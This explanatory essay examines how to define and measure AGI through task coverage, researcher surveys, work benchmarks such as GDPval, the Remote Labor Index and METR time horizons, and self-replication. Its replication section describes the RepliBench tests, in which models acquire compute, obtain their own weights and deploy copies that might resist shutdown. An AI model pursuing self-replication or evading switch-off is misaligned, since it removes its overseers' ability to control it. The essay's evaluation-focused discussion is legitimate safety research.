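A hypothetical economy has five jobs (bookkeeper, nurse, lorry driver, cook and teacher), each made up of ten tasks. One system can do nine of the ten tasks in every job. It can't, for example, calm a frightened patient or keep order in a classroom. Its task coverage is 90%, because it does 45 of the 50 tasks, but its coverage of whole jobs is 0%, because it can't do any of them from start to finish. A second system does every task in four of the jobs and half the tasks in the fifth. Its task coverage is also 90%, but its coverage of whole jobs is 80%.

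The 90% figure gives every task equal weight. If the one task in each job that the first system can't do takes up 12 hours of a 40-hour week, weighting tasks by hours lowers coverage to 70%. Coverage also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If each missing task is split into five smaller ones, such as calming a child and calming an adult before surgery, each job has 14 tasks. The same system then does 45 of 70 tasks, or 64%.

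Weighting tasks by wages is harder, because employers pay for jobs, not separate tasks. An evaluator has to divide each wage among the job's tasks, and dividing it by time is easy but can undervalue short tasks. An airline pilot, for example, spends only a few minutes of a long flight landing the aeroplane, but the landing is surely worth more to the airline than a few minutes' pay.

People could lose their jobs even to a system that scores 0% for whole jobs. Suppose each of the five jobs employs ten people and each task takes equal time. The first system leaves every worker with a tenth of a week's work, so an employer could combine what remains of ten jobs into one, and 45 of the 50 workers might lose their jobs. Some of the remaining work can't be combined, though. Ten classrooms, for example, need ten people to keep order at the same time. Anyone forecasting employment needs to know which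 tasks a system can't do, as well as how many.

### The year of the list

A task list also needs a date, because machines take over some tasks, as they did with calculating by hand. *AGI Defined*, an unsigned column from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, applies the charter's wording to the early 1900s, when agriculture made up 70% of the world's work. According to the column, the internal combustion engine would have met the definition then.

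Read strictly, it wouldn't have. An engine is not "highly autonomous", since somebody has to drive the tractor, and an engine by itself doesn't milk cows or pick fruit. A proper task list would have shown this. But the objection is right that the date matters. Suppose machines take over all farm work and nothing else. If tasks are weighted by the number of workers, the machines cover 70% of human work on a list from the early 1900s, but perhaps 2% on a list from a rich country today, where few people farm.

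If the task list is kept current, scores can stay flat for decades while the machines improve enormously. Fixing the list to one year avoids this, but it means testing machines on work that nobody wants any more. Morris and colleagues preferred a "living benchmark" to which researchers could keep adding tasks, but scores from different years would then refer to different lists. Statisticians have a similar problem with the basket of goods behind a price index, and they often publish one figure for a fixed basket and another for an updated one. An evaluator could do the same with task lists.

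### Unpaid work

O\*NET describes occupations, so it lists a nursery worker's care for a toddler but not a parent's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that a definition based on economically valuable work assumes that other work is worth less. They see similar values in Nilsson's employment test and in a proposal by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar to test whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months.

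Care is probably the clearest case for counting unpaid work. If two neighbours paid each other to look after their children, the work would become part of the paid economy, but the children would receive the same care. Leaving out unpaid work can also change whether a system does "most" work. Suppose people in a village do 100 hours of paid work and 80 hours of unpaid care and housework a week, and a system could do 75 of the paid hours but only 10 of the unpaid ones. It could do 75% of the paid work but only 47% of all the work.

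One reply to the complaint about missing unpaid work is that anyone can add it once the list is public. Time-use surveys could supply the hours, and the wages of paid carers could supply a rough price. This answers the complaint and is a good reason to prefer a stated list to a phrase such as "economically valuable". It doesn't settle who gets to amend the list. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think this should involve wide public participation. Evaluators would also still need a way to judge the work. If an old man values a visit mainly because the visitor is his daughter, they would have to decide whether that belongs to the task.

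### All tasks and all occupations

Surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, show how much answers can depend on whether a question is about tasks or jobs. Since 2016 the project has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues, in two ways, when machines will be able to do everything people do. The task question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The occupation question is about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, the project tells respondents to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

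*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts calculate the headline dates. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The headline date is the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. People often call this date a median, but it is not the middle answer in a list of dates.

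*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the new dates as 2042 and 2098.

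| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 (published 2026) | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The gap between the two forecasts has almost halved in years, but so has the expected wait for both events. In all three surveys, the wait for all occupations was about four times as long as the wait for all tasks (74 years and 18 years in the latest), so researchers still seem to treat the two questions about as differently as before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also reports a gap in 2016, before the surveys in the table. The median answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, while the combined forecast for all tasks was 45 years.

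The latest dates have other weaknesses. The researchers answered in December 2024, so their views were more than 18 months old at publication. AI Impacts received responses from only 10% of the email addresses. Its sample probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it was drawn from.

Taken literally, the dates are in the wrong order. If occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than such machines do. The five-job economy can't explain the gap, because it shows only that a system may do 90% of the tasks without doing any whole job, and these machines can do every task.

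Individual researchers need not have contradicted themselves, because AI Impacts puts the two questions to different people. However, it chooses at random who gets each question, as Grace explains in *FAQ*, a page about the methods of the surveys she leads. The occupation question is therefore unlikely to have gone to the more cautious researchers in survey after survey.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* identifies two differences between the questions besides their definitions. Only the task question asks respondents to assume that science will continue without major disruption, and the occupation question follows several others about when machines could take over particular occupations. The assumption seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a century. The earlier questions could matter more, since someone who has just thought about a difficult occupation may find it harder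 to imagine machines doing all of them. People may also think of an occupation as more than its tasks. A nurse has to notice what needs doing next and answer for mistakes, and a list of tasks can easily omit both. Researchers who understood the words this way could give a later date for occupations without contradicting themselves.

Another possible explanation is that respondents expect people to bar machines from some jobs. In *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers this and asks whether researchers really expect the world to have such capable machines and "effectively sit on that for several generations". A ban would delay adoption, which respondents were told to ignore in both questions, but some may have had a ban in mind anyway.

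Wording in this broad sense probably explains most of the gap, since random groups from one population were asked about nearly the same event. But nobody has shown which part of the wording is responsible, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the latest survey don't know why the gap is so large. An experiment could use the same introduction for both groups and change only "task" to "occupation". AI Impacts instead keeps its questions almost identical from year to year, which makes the surveys comparable but doesn't separate the possible causes.

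A headline that gives only the task date therefore makes researchers look more confident of early human-level AI than they are. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its own headline date was biased because it left out the occupation answers. Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to both questions. This would summarize the researchers' views more fairly, though the resulting date would not answer either question as worded.

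A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a much earlier date for another demanding definition. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median expert's date was 2050. The removal of physical work may not explain all of the 48 years between this and 2098, because the institute asked different people, in spring 2026, and its date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which excludes the latest answers.

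### Which people to compare the machine with

A typical adult is too low a standard for specialised tasks. Most adults can't translate a contract from Finnish into Portuguese, so a system that gets one sentence in ten right would beat them. Professional translators are a better comparison. But if an evaluator uses specialists as the standard for every task on a long list, the system has to match bookkeepers at bookkeeping, surgeons at surgery and so on, which no single person has ever done.

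The computer scientist Viliam Lisý wanted a test that would settle whether a system is AGI, and suggested in a conversation that an AI able to replace more than half of all the jobs people can currently do would definitely qualify. The other participant later wrote up the conversation, inventing most of the details because he had forgotten them. He objected that nobody, living or dead, could do more than half of all jobs, let alone do each better than the average worker. In his view, a superintelligence would pass the test, but a machine with merely human abilities would not.

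The objection shows that a system could fail Lisý's test and still be AGI, but not that a system could pass without being AGI. The test may therefore still be useful for confirming that AGI has arrived.

One reader of the account denied that the test was beyond human ability. He was confident he could do more than half of human jobs, one at a time, with about three weeks' training, if he understood every language. Many people are cashiers, administrators or assembly-line workers, jobs he thought were not hard to learn. Another reader pointed out that the claim depends on whether "half of all jobs" counts workers or occupations. Suppose 100 people work in ten occupations, and 60 of them work in three that are easy to learn. Someone who learns those three can do the jobs of 60% of the workers but only 30% of the occupations. The claim is plausible when counting workers, but much less so when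 counting occupations.

Nilsson's employment test requires machines to have at least the potential to automate economically important jobs completely. In *What is AGI?*, MIRI suggests making this testable by agreeing on a list of such jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams that lorry drivers in the United States take for their commercial licence. MIRI concedes that the test is a bit "unfair", because probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But it argues that some unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them if they could spend a lifetime on each skill, and that a machine that never slept and had a near-perfect memory should be able to train itself much faster.

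This reply makes the test less arbitrary, but it replaces a real person with an imaginary one who has hundreds of lifetimes. Vocational exams, like university exams, assume a human candidate. An examiner watching a learner reverse a lorry doesn't check whether the learner can recognise a child in the road, because nearly everyone can.

A different reply is that the right comparison is with humanity as a whole, so no individual has to pass. Ray Kurzweil defined the goal as a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can, a standard that people meet only collectively. This standard suits someone asking whether machines could run an economy, since economies depend on millions of specialists, but it is far too high for someone asking whether a machine is as intelligent as a person.

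If the human standard is a whole population, it seems fair to compare it with a collection of specialised systems. But MIRI denies that a "Kludge AI", made by joining many narrow programs together, would have general intelligence, because it might be unable to solve unfamiliar problems or apply what it learned in one field to another. Such a system might still satisfy an employer if it had a program for every job.

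One compromise is to compare the machine with a typical person who has had a stated amount of training in the task, such as a month. This avoids the absurd result in the case of the Finnish contract without requiring the machine to match a genius. A month suits cashiers' work better than surgery, however, so the training time would probably have to vary by task.

The choice of human standard affects the test case. A system that can't write a good novel may still match a typical adult, since most adults can't write one either, but it falls short of humanity as a whole, which has produced many good novels.

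### Ability and adoption

Nilsson first described his test in terms of machines performing the jobs that people ordinarily do. As MIRI points out, he later said that people only needed to be able to automate those jobs, not to have done so. He made the change partly because many present jobs would disappear, as buggy-whip making did. The change also prevents a machine from failing the test because of a union agreement, a licensing law or a cautious manager.

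AI Impacts requires machines to work both better and more cheaply than people. A system that does a $50 job superbly for $500 fails that condition, but it could pass a year later without improving at all, because computing had become cheaper. An evaluator interested only in ability should therefore ignore cost, but one trying to predict what firms will do needs to include it.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do can differ widely from forecasts of how much people will use it. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked people how much of their own current work AI would be able to do by 2030. More than half of the staff at Anthropic, the AI company that ran the survey, expected it to be at least 80%, compared with 5% of US workers. Portfolio cites a panel of experts who expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. These forecasts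 come from different groups, but the same people could consistently make both, since one is about ability and the other about use.

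## Measuring how much paid work a system can do

After choosing the tasks and a human standard, evaluators must decide whether each piece of work is good enough. They can run an automatic check, mark the work against a rubric, or ask professionals to compare it with human work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three tests of paid computer work, on which the best AI scores in February 2026 were 74%, 30% and 4%. The tests contain different kinds of work and judge it in different ways, so none of these scores can be taken as the share of office work that AI can do.

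### Automatic checks, rubrics and blind comparison

An automatic check is a program that decides whether the output is right, for example by running the system's software and comparing the results with known answers. It costs little to run and gives the same result every time, so evaluators can repeat the test on every new model. But it only works if someone can write the criterion as a program, which rules out most reports, designs and advice. Automatic checks also tend to make systems look more capable than they are. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that this works best on tasks that a program can score, so a model that does well on those tasks may do worse on the rest of the same job.

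A rubric is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade work. APEX-Agents, one of the three tests, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and a language model checks each answer against a list of separate facts. Brand and Burnham think this is reasonable because the facts are fairly objective. Rubrics work less well for design. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tried them and found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

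A system's score also depends on how evaluators combine the criteria in a rubric. Suppose a report has to meet 20 criteria and a system has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. Its average score is 95%, but it meets all 20 criteria only 36% of the time. The 36% is the relevant measure for a client who needs every figure in the report to be right.

In a blind comparison, professionals choose the better of two pieces of work, one by a human and one by a machine, without knowing which is which. They can consider things that nobody thought to write down, such as tone or a confusing layout. The method is expensive, though, and professionals often disagree with each other. They can also sometimes recognize the machine's work by its style. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, its own models often used em dashes, Anthropic's Claude models often wrote in the first person, and the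 Grok model occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A preference also doesn't show whether the work is usable, since a client might reject both pieces or be happy with either.

These methods can give different results for the same work. The company Artificial Analysis (2026) tests AI models on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rubric and in comparisons of analytical quality, but worse in comparisons of presentation. Which model is better for consulting work therefore depends on how much the client cares about presentation.

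### GDPval: one deliverable at a time

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's test of paid work that people do at a computer. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and, within each sector, the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, after weighting the tasks by relevance, importance and frequency. Workers in the 44 selected occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

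Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, such as a finished document or spreadsheet. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote for a prospective client from a price list while complying with World Health Organization standards. The average task takes a professional seven hours. There are 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI's headline scores come from a public subset of 220, five for each occupation.

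An expert in the occupation grades each deliverable by reading the request and ranking the unlabelled human and machine versions. The model wins if the expert prefers its version and ties if the expert finds the two equally good. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so testing one model took experts roughly 2,000 hours.

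At the launch in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, ahead of OpenAI's own models, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. This was close to parity but below it. Parity on this measure is somewhat above 50% because ties count for both sides. If two equally good professionals tied on 20% of tasks, each would win 40% and score 60%.

By February 2026 the leading model had passed that point. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, which gives the 74% in Brand and Burnham's review. Experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's. This is a strong result, but each comparison is with one professional's attempt, not the best anyone could do. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are, because a badly formatted table and a dangerous error in a medical document each count as one loss.

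OpenAI did not include GDPval in the score tables it published with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the 74% is for a model it has since replaced. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, on the 220 public tasks. It reports Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Claude Opus 5.5 has the highest rating, 1866, so it should beat DeepSeek's model in about 82% of comparisons. The ratings only compare models with each other and include no human work, so they don't show how often either model would beat a professional.

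GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA, which means losing about 56% of direct comparisons between the two. It also took fewer steps per task, 24 compared with 45. A model can evidently improve at mathematics and programming without getting better at producing ordinary office documents.

Some GDPval tasks have also become easier over time. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the benchmark's tasks are written for a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with internet access can now look up what happened.

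### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from complete projects. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 freelancers, mostly through the online marketplace Upwork, and bought samples of work they had already done. They collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements, web games and data analysis. The projects took people 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours, and their average price was $633.

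Three evaluators each compare the AI's work on a project with the freelancer's, knowing which is which, and judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work. To pass, it must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's version. The majority decides whether a project passes, and the automation rate is the share of projects that do.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts. The higher figure is weak evidence that evaluators can agree on the difficult cases, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The team also expects agreement to fall as the AI work gets more complex.

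At the launch in October 2025, the best system, a commercial agent called Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Across the systems tested, about 18% of deliverables had corrupt files or similar technical faults, and 36% were incomplete, such as an eight-second video when the client asked for eight minutes. The successes were mostly creative projects, including sound effects for a retro game and logo and advertisement designs.

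The best score has since risen quickly. It reached 4.2% in February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about 38 of the 240 projects. (The 16.1% for Fable 5 in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* comes from an earlier count of only 218 projects.) Fable 5 was still first on the official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were released. The leaderboard gives no margin of error, but treating the projects as a random sample of similar work gives a range of roughly 12% to 21% for Fable 5.

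Better harnesses probably account for some of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until the work was satisfactory or the budget ran out. But harnesses can't explain the whole rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after the evaluators had extended the time limit and installed more software.

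The acceptance rule can also make steady progress look sudden. A system scores no higher when its floor plans improve from terrible to almost acceptable, but a small further improvement can then make many of them pass at once. At the launch, direct comparisons between AI systems showed newer ones getting closer to acceptable work, though nearly all of them still failed. In more than 60,000 ratings of text-based work, Mertens and colleagues similarly found that abilities mostly improved gradually across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few.

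Checking projects by hand is slow, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched the human evaluators'. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators had passed 6.3%. We can see how this can happen from one project, in which a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D file to see this, and AI judges are bad at operating such software for the same reason that AI workers are. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress but not for estimating how much work a system can do.

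### METR's time horizon

METR measures ability by the length of task a system can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and then ran AI models on the same ones. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long the task takes a person. In simplified form:

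chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is the time a human takes, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. If a model's horizon is four hours and *b* is 1, it succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. For an employer who needs the work to be right 80% of the time, this model's horizon is therefore one hour.

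*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) explains that a system's time horizon is not how long it can work unattended. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours, or it might work on the task all night and fail.

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, and Kwa and colleagues put that of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, at around 110 minutes. They found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR now treats values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and some recent models are past that limit. To find where success falls to 50%, an evaluator needs plenty of tasks long enough for the model to fail. If nearly all the tasks are shorter than that, the estimate depends on a few long ones and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length.

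The curve may also be the wrong shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks and finds that how long a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI. But the relationship has a marked kink between 2 and 30 minutes that a single smooth curve can't follow.

The relationship between task length and success may not hold outside software, which is a larger problem for anyone interested in all paid work. The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that success did not fall as projects got longer and, if anything, rose slightly. Models could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. An architect can therefore infer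 very little from a 16-hour horizon for software. METR's *AGI* defines AGI as automating the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. One month of full-time work is about 167 hours, so a 16-hour horizon would also fall well short of that definition.

### From deliverables to whole jobs

In February 2026 the best score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. Part of this gap comes from the kind of output required, so the gap alone doesn't show that AI can do tasks but not projects. GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, while the RLI mostly requires images, video, sound and 3D models, at which current systems are weaker. The RLI projects are also self-contained, like the GDPval tasks, since the system receives everything it needs at the start.

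Real jobs are usually less tidy. An accountant may spend the morning finding out which of three spreadsheets is current and what the client actually wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, the model they tested did worse. APEX-Agents comes closer to office life by burying the relevant files among duplicates and unrelated projects, and the best score there was 30%, on tasks that take an expert only about two hours. (Its creators also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, so missing context isn't the only explanation.)

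Longer work also gives mistakes more chances to accumulate. A system that does each step correctly 97% of the time, and never notices an error, will complete 20 steps without a mistake 54% of the time and 100 steps only 5% of the time. A person who makes mistakes just as often can still finish, because people usually notice their mistakes and go back to fix them. A system's ability to check its own work may therefore matter more than the length of the work, which would fit the RLI's finding about project length.

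GDPval provides direct evidence that a system does better work when it checks its own output. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval had stray black squares in them. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general instruction to convert files to images and inspect them before finishing. The squares disappeared, and the share of runs in which the system looked at its own output rose from 15% to 97%. The model's win rate also rose by about five percentage points. In the RLI, many failures came from systems that could not tell that a building or a game looked wrong.

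Neither test measures coordination. The RLI leaves out tutoring, which requires a client to be present, and project management, which requires a team. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on communication between people. A system could score 100% on both and still be unable to persuade a colleague to send it information on time. Brand and Burnham expect systems with high scores to change jobs before eliminating them. Workers would spend less time producing documents and more time delegating work and checking it, as programmers have begun to do.

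### Running a small business

Running a company for months tests many of these abilities together. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra replied in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, to people who had said that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI. She wrote that it could not manage a profitable vending machine. She didn't think a better prompt or harness would fix this, because AI agents were still worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory.

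Each task in running a vending machine is easy, whether ordering crisps, setting a price or emptying the cash box. The hard part is noticing in March that nobody buys the expensive crisps, and remembering in June which supplier delivered late. Small errors also cost money until somebody corrects them. The owner can easily score the result by checking the bank balance, but profit also depends on luck and location. A fair test would give a human manager an equivalent machine, or use enough machines for the luck to even out.

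Cotra's claim was about a model from late 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger ones since. The multi-week projects in AA-Briefcase are a little closer to running a business than GDPval is, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher on them than its predecessor, which suggests that models are improving at long, connected work. But the benchmark ranks models against each other by the documents they produce, so its scores don't measure whether any of them would keep a vending machine in profit. The counterexample is weak evidence about current systems until a new trial tests whether it still holds.

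### Physical work

All of these tests take place on a computer. GDPval covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which OpenAI calculated total wages. An occupation could qualify with up to 40% of its tasks, by weight, being physical, and the test leaves those tasks out. The RLI excludes all physical work, including photography that requires the photographer to go somewhere.

Tests of robots are at a much earlier stage. Artificial Analysis has built a preliminary benchmark in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. This is a good way to test whether a system can learn a physical task, but ten simulated tasks are far too few to estimate what share of the world's cooking,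 nursing and building a machine could do. Most physical work has no coverage figure comparable to the 74% or the 15.8%.

### What a coverage claim should state

A claim that a system "can do 16% of remote work" leaves out most of what a reader needs to know. The result for Fable 5 shows what a fuller claim would include.

| What to state | Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|
| Task list | 240 self-contained digital projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork |
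| Weights | Every project counts equally |
| Human standard | The professional who originally did the project |
| Success rate | 15.8% |
| Cost | A limit of $150 per project, not counting human evaluation |
| Human help | A complete brief at the start, then none |

The weights can change the result considerably. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects at the launch, but those projects were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, so its score weighted by price was 1.2%.

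Cost matters because a client pays for failures as well as successes. If Fable 5 had spent its $150 limit on each of the 240 projects, the total would have been $36,000, or about $950 for each of the 38 that passed, more than the average freelancer's price. The real figure is lower because most projects finished below the limit, but someone also has to check which projects passed.

The claim should also name the harness and the version of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a business-workflow test created by the software company Zapier. Artificial Analysis gives the same model 69% on its own implementation. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 18.1% and 60%. Someone who took one model's score from OpenAI and the other's from Artificial Analysis could make either model look far better than the other.

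The test case does every scorable task, and no system tested so far comes close. The clearest evidence comes from tests with fixed criteria, where failure can't be a matter of taste. In OpenAI's own results, GPT-6 Astra fails about 42% of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of jobs done through a computer's command line. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, it meets every criterion in only 31% of attempts, according to Artificial Analysis. The RLI is less direct evidence because some of the work fails for looking amateurish, but some fails by any standard, such as an empty file or a video that stops after eight seconds.

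No number of successes can prove that a system can do every scorable task, although one failure is enough to disprove it. A system that passed all 240 RLI projects might still fail on about 1% of similar ones, and it wouldn't have been tested on physical work such as welding a pipe.

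## Testing whether a system can reproduce itself

A replication test doesn't need a list of tasks, because it only checks whether the system can produce a second working system. But testers still have to decide what counts as a copy and what people may supply. Depending on those decisions, the test could be one that computer viruses already pass or one that no machine has come close to passing.

### Four levels of self-replication

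An AI system is software that runs on chips in data centres, which depend on power stations, mines and factories. A system could reproduce any part of this and leave the rest to people.

| Level | What the system does | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Copying software | Puts a working copy of its files on another computer | The computer, and the money to run it |
| Obtaining computers | Gets money and rents machines for its copies | The data centres and their staff |
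| Running data centres | Keeps the power, cooling and machines working and does the repairs | New chips, spare parts and fuel |
| Rebuilding the industry | Makes everything from raw materials, including chips, power stations and robots | Nothing |

The difference between running a data centre and rebuilding the industry that supplies it can take years to show. Suppose robots can do every possible repair in a data centre, but 5% of the remaining servers fail beyond repair each year and no new ones arrive. After 14 years, fewer than half are left. In the first year the system would have looked self-sufficient, because people had already made nearly everything it needed.

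Proposals that mention replication often leave the level of replication unspecified. The "self-sustaining AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, could mean an AI that can rebuild industry or one that just earns enough to keep buying chips from human firms. Gubrud clearly had industry in mind, since he was writing about automated production.

### Tests of software replication

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench in April 2025. Its 20 groups of tasks cover four abilities: acquiring money and computing power, getting hold of a model's files, setting up a copy on another computer, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups, and on 9 when the institute used only their hardest versions. The models had more trouble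 with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

These scores give the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, which is much easier than succeeding on the first. A system that succeeds on only 7% of attempts has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. In real life, a system may not get ten attempts, because a company that notices something odd about a new customer may close the account after one.

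The institute also tested the abilities separately. Real replication requires all of them in sequence, which gives mistakes more chances to accumulate, and the copies would then have to survive people's efforts to switch them off. The institute concluded that the models did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, although they were improving quickly. AI companies have since replaced all five models, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even a perfect score would show only that a system can spread across computers that people build and maintain.

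### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could make a complete copy of itself. Some people thought this was impossible because machines could only make things simpler than themselves. They argued that an assembly line can make cars, but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) also describe a logical objection in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*. To copy itself, a machine seems to need a description of itself, but the description is part of the machine, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on forever.

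Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use the description in two ways. His design has a building unit, a copying unit and a control unit, as *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the subject, explains. Call the three units together M, and give M a tape that describes M but not the tape. The machine then reproduces in three steps:

1. The building unit follows the tape as instructions and builds a new M, which has no tape yet.
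2. The copying unit duplicates the tape without interpreting it, as a photocopier would.
3. The control unit gives the duplicate to the new machine and starts it.

The parent and the offspring now each consist of M and a tape that describes M. The tape doesn't have to describe itself, because the machine copies it instead of building it from instructions. Living cells likewise read their DNA to make proteins and copy it when they divide. Von Neumann worked out his design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

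John von Neumann imagined a physical self-reproducing machine floating in a "sea" of spare parts. The machine picks up a part, checks whether it is the one specified on its instruction tape, and either attaches it or throws it back. He proved his results for a more abstract version, built on a grid whose squares can each be in one of 29 states. One machine and its tape need about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

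Von Neumann recognised that the choice of parts can make self-reproduction trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath give the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into an otherwise complete robot. A model copying its files to a rented server is a bit like this, with the server as the nearly finished robot and the files as the fuse. A replication test should therefore state which parts are supplied to the system. In von Neumann's physical version, all the parts are supplied, and his theory doesn't cover where the machine gets energy or how it repairs damage.

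### NASA's lunar factory

In 1980, a team in a ten-week NASA summer study tried to design a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. NASA would land a small "seed" factory on the Moon, where it would either grow or build copies of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives the main figures.

| Feature | Figure in the design |
|---|---|
| Mass of the seed | 100 tonnes |
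| Diameter once unpacked | 120 metres |
| Power | 1.7 megawatts |
| Time to unpack | 1 year |
| Time to make a copy | 1 year |
| Chip-making plant | 7 tonnes, using about 20 kilowatts |

Paving robots would melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots would dig a circular pit around the factory and bring back soil. A chemical plant would extract the elements the factory needed from this soil, and other sections would turn them into parts and assemble the parts into machines. A roof of solar cells would spread outwards as the factory grew.

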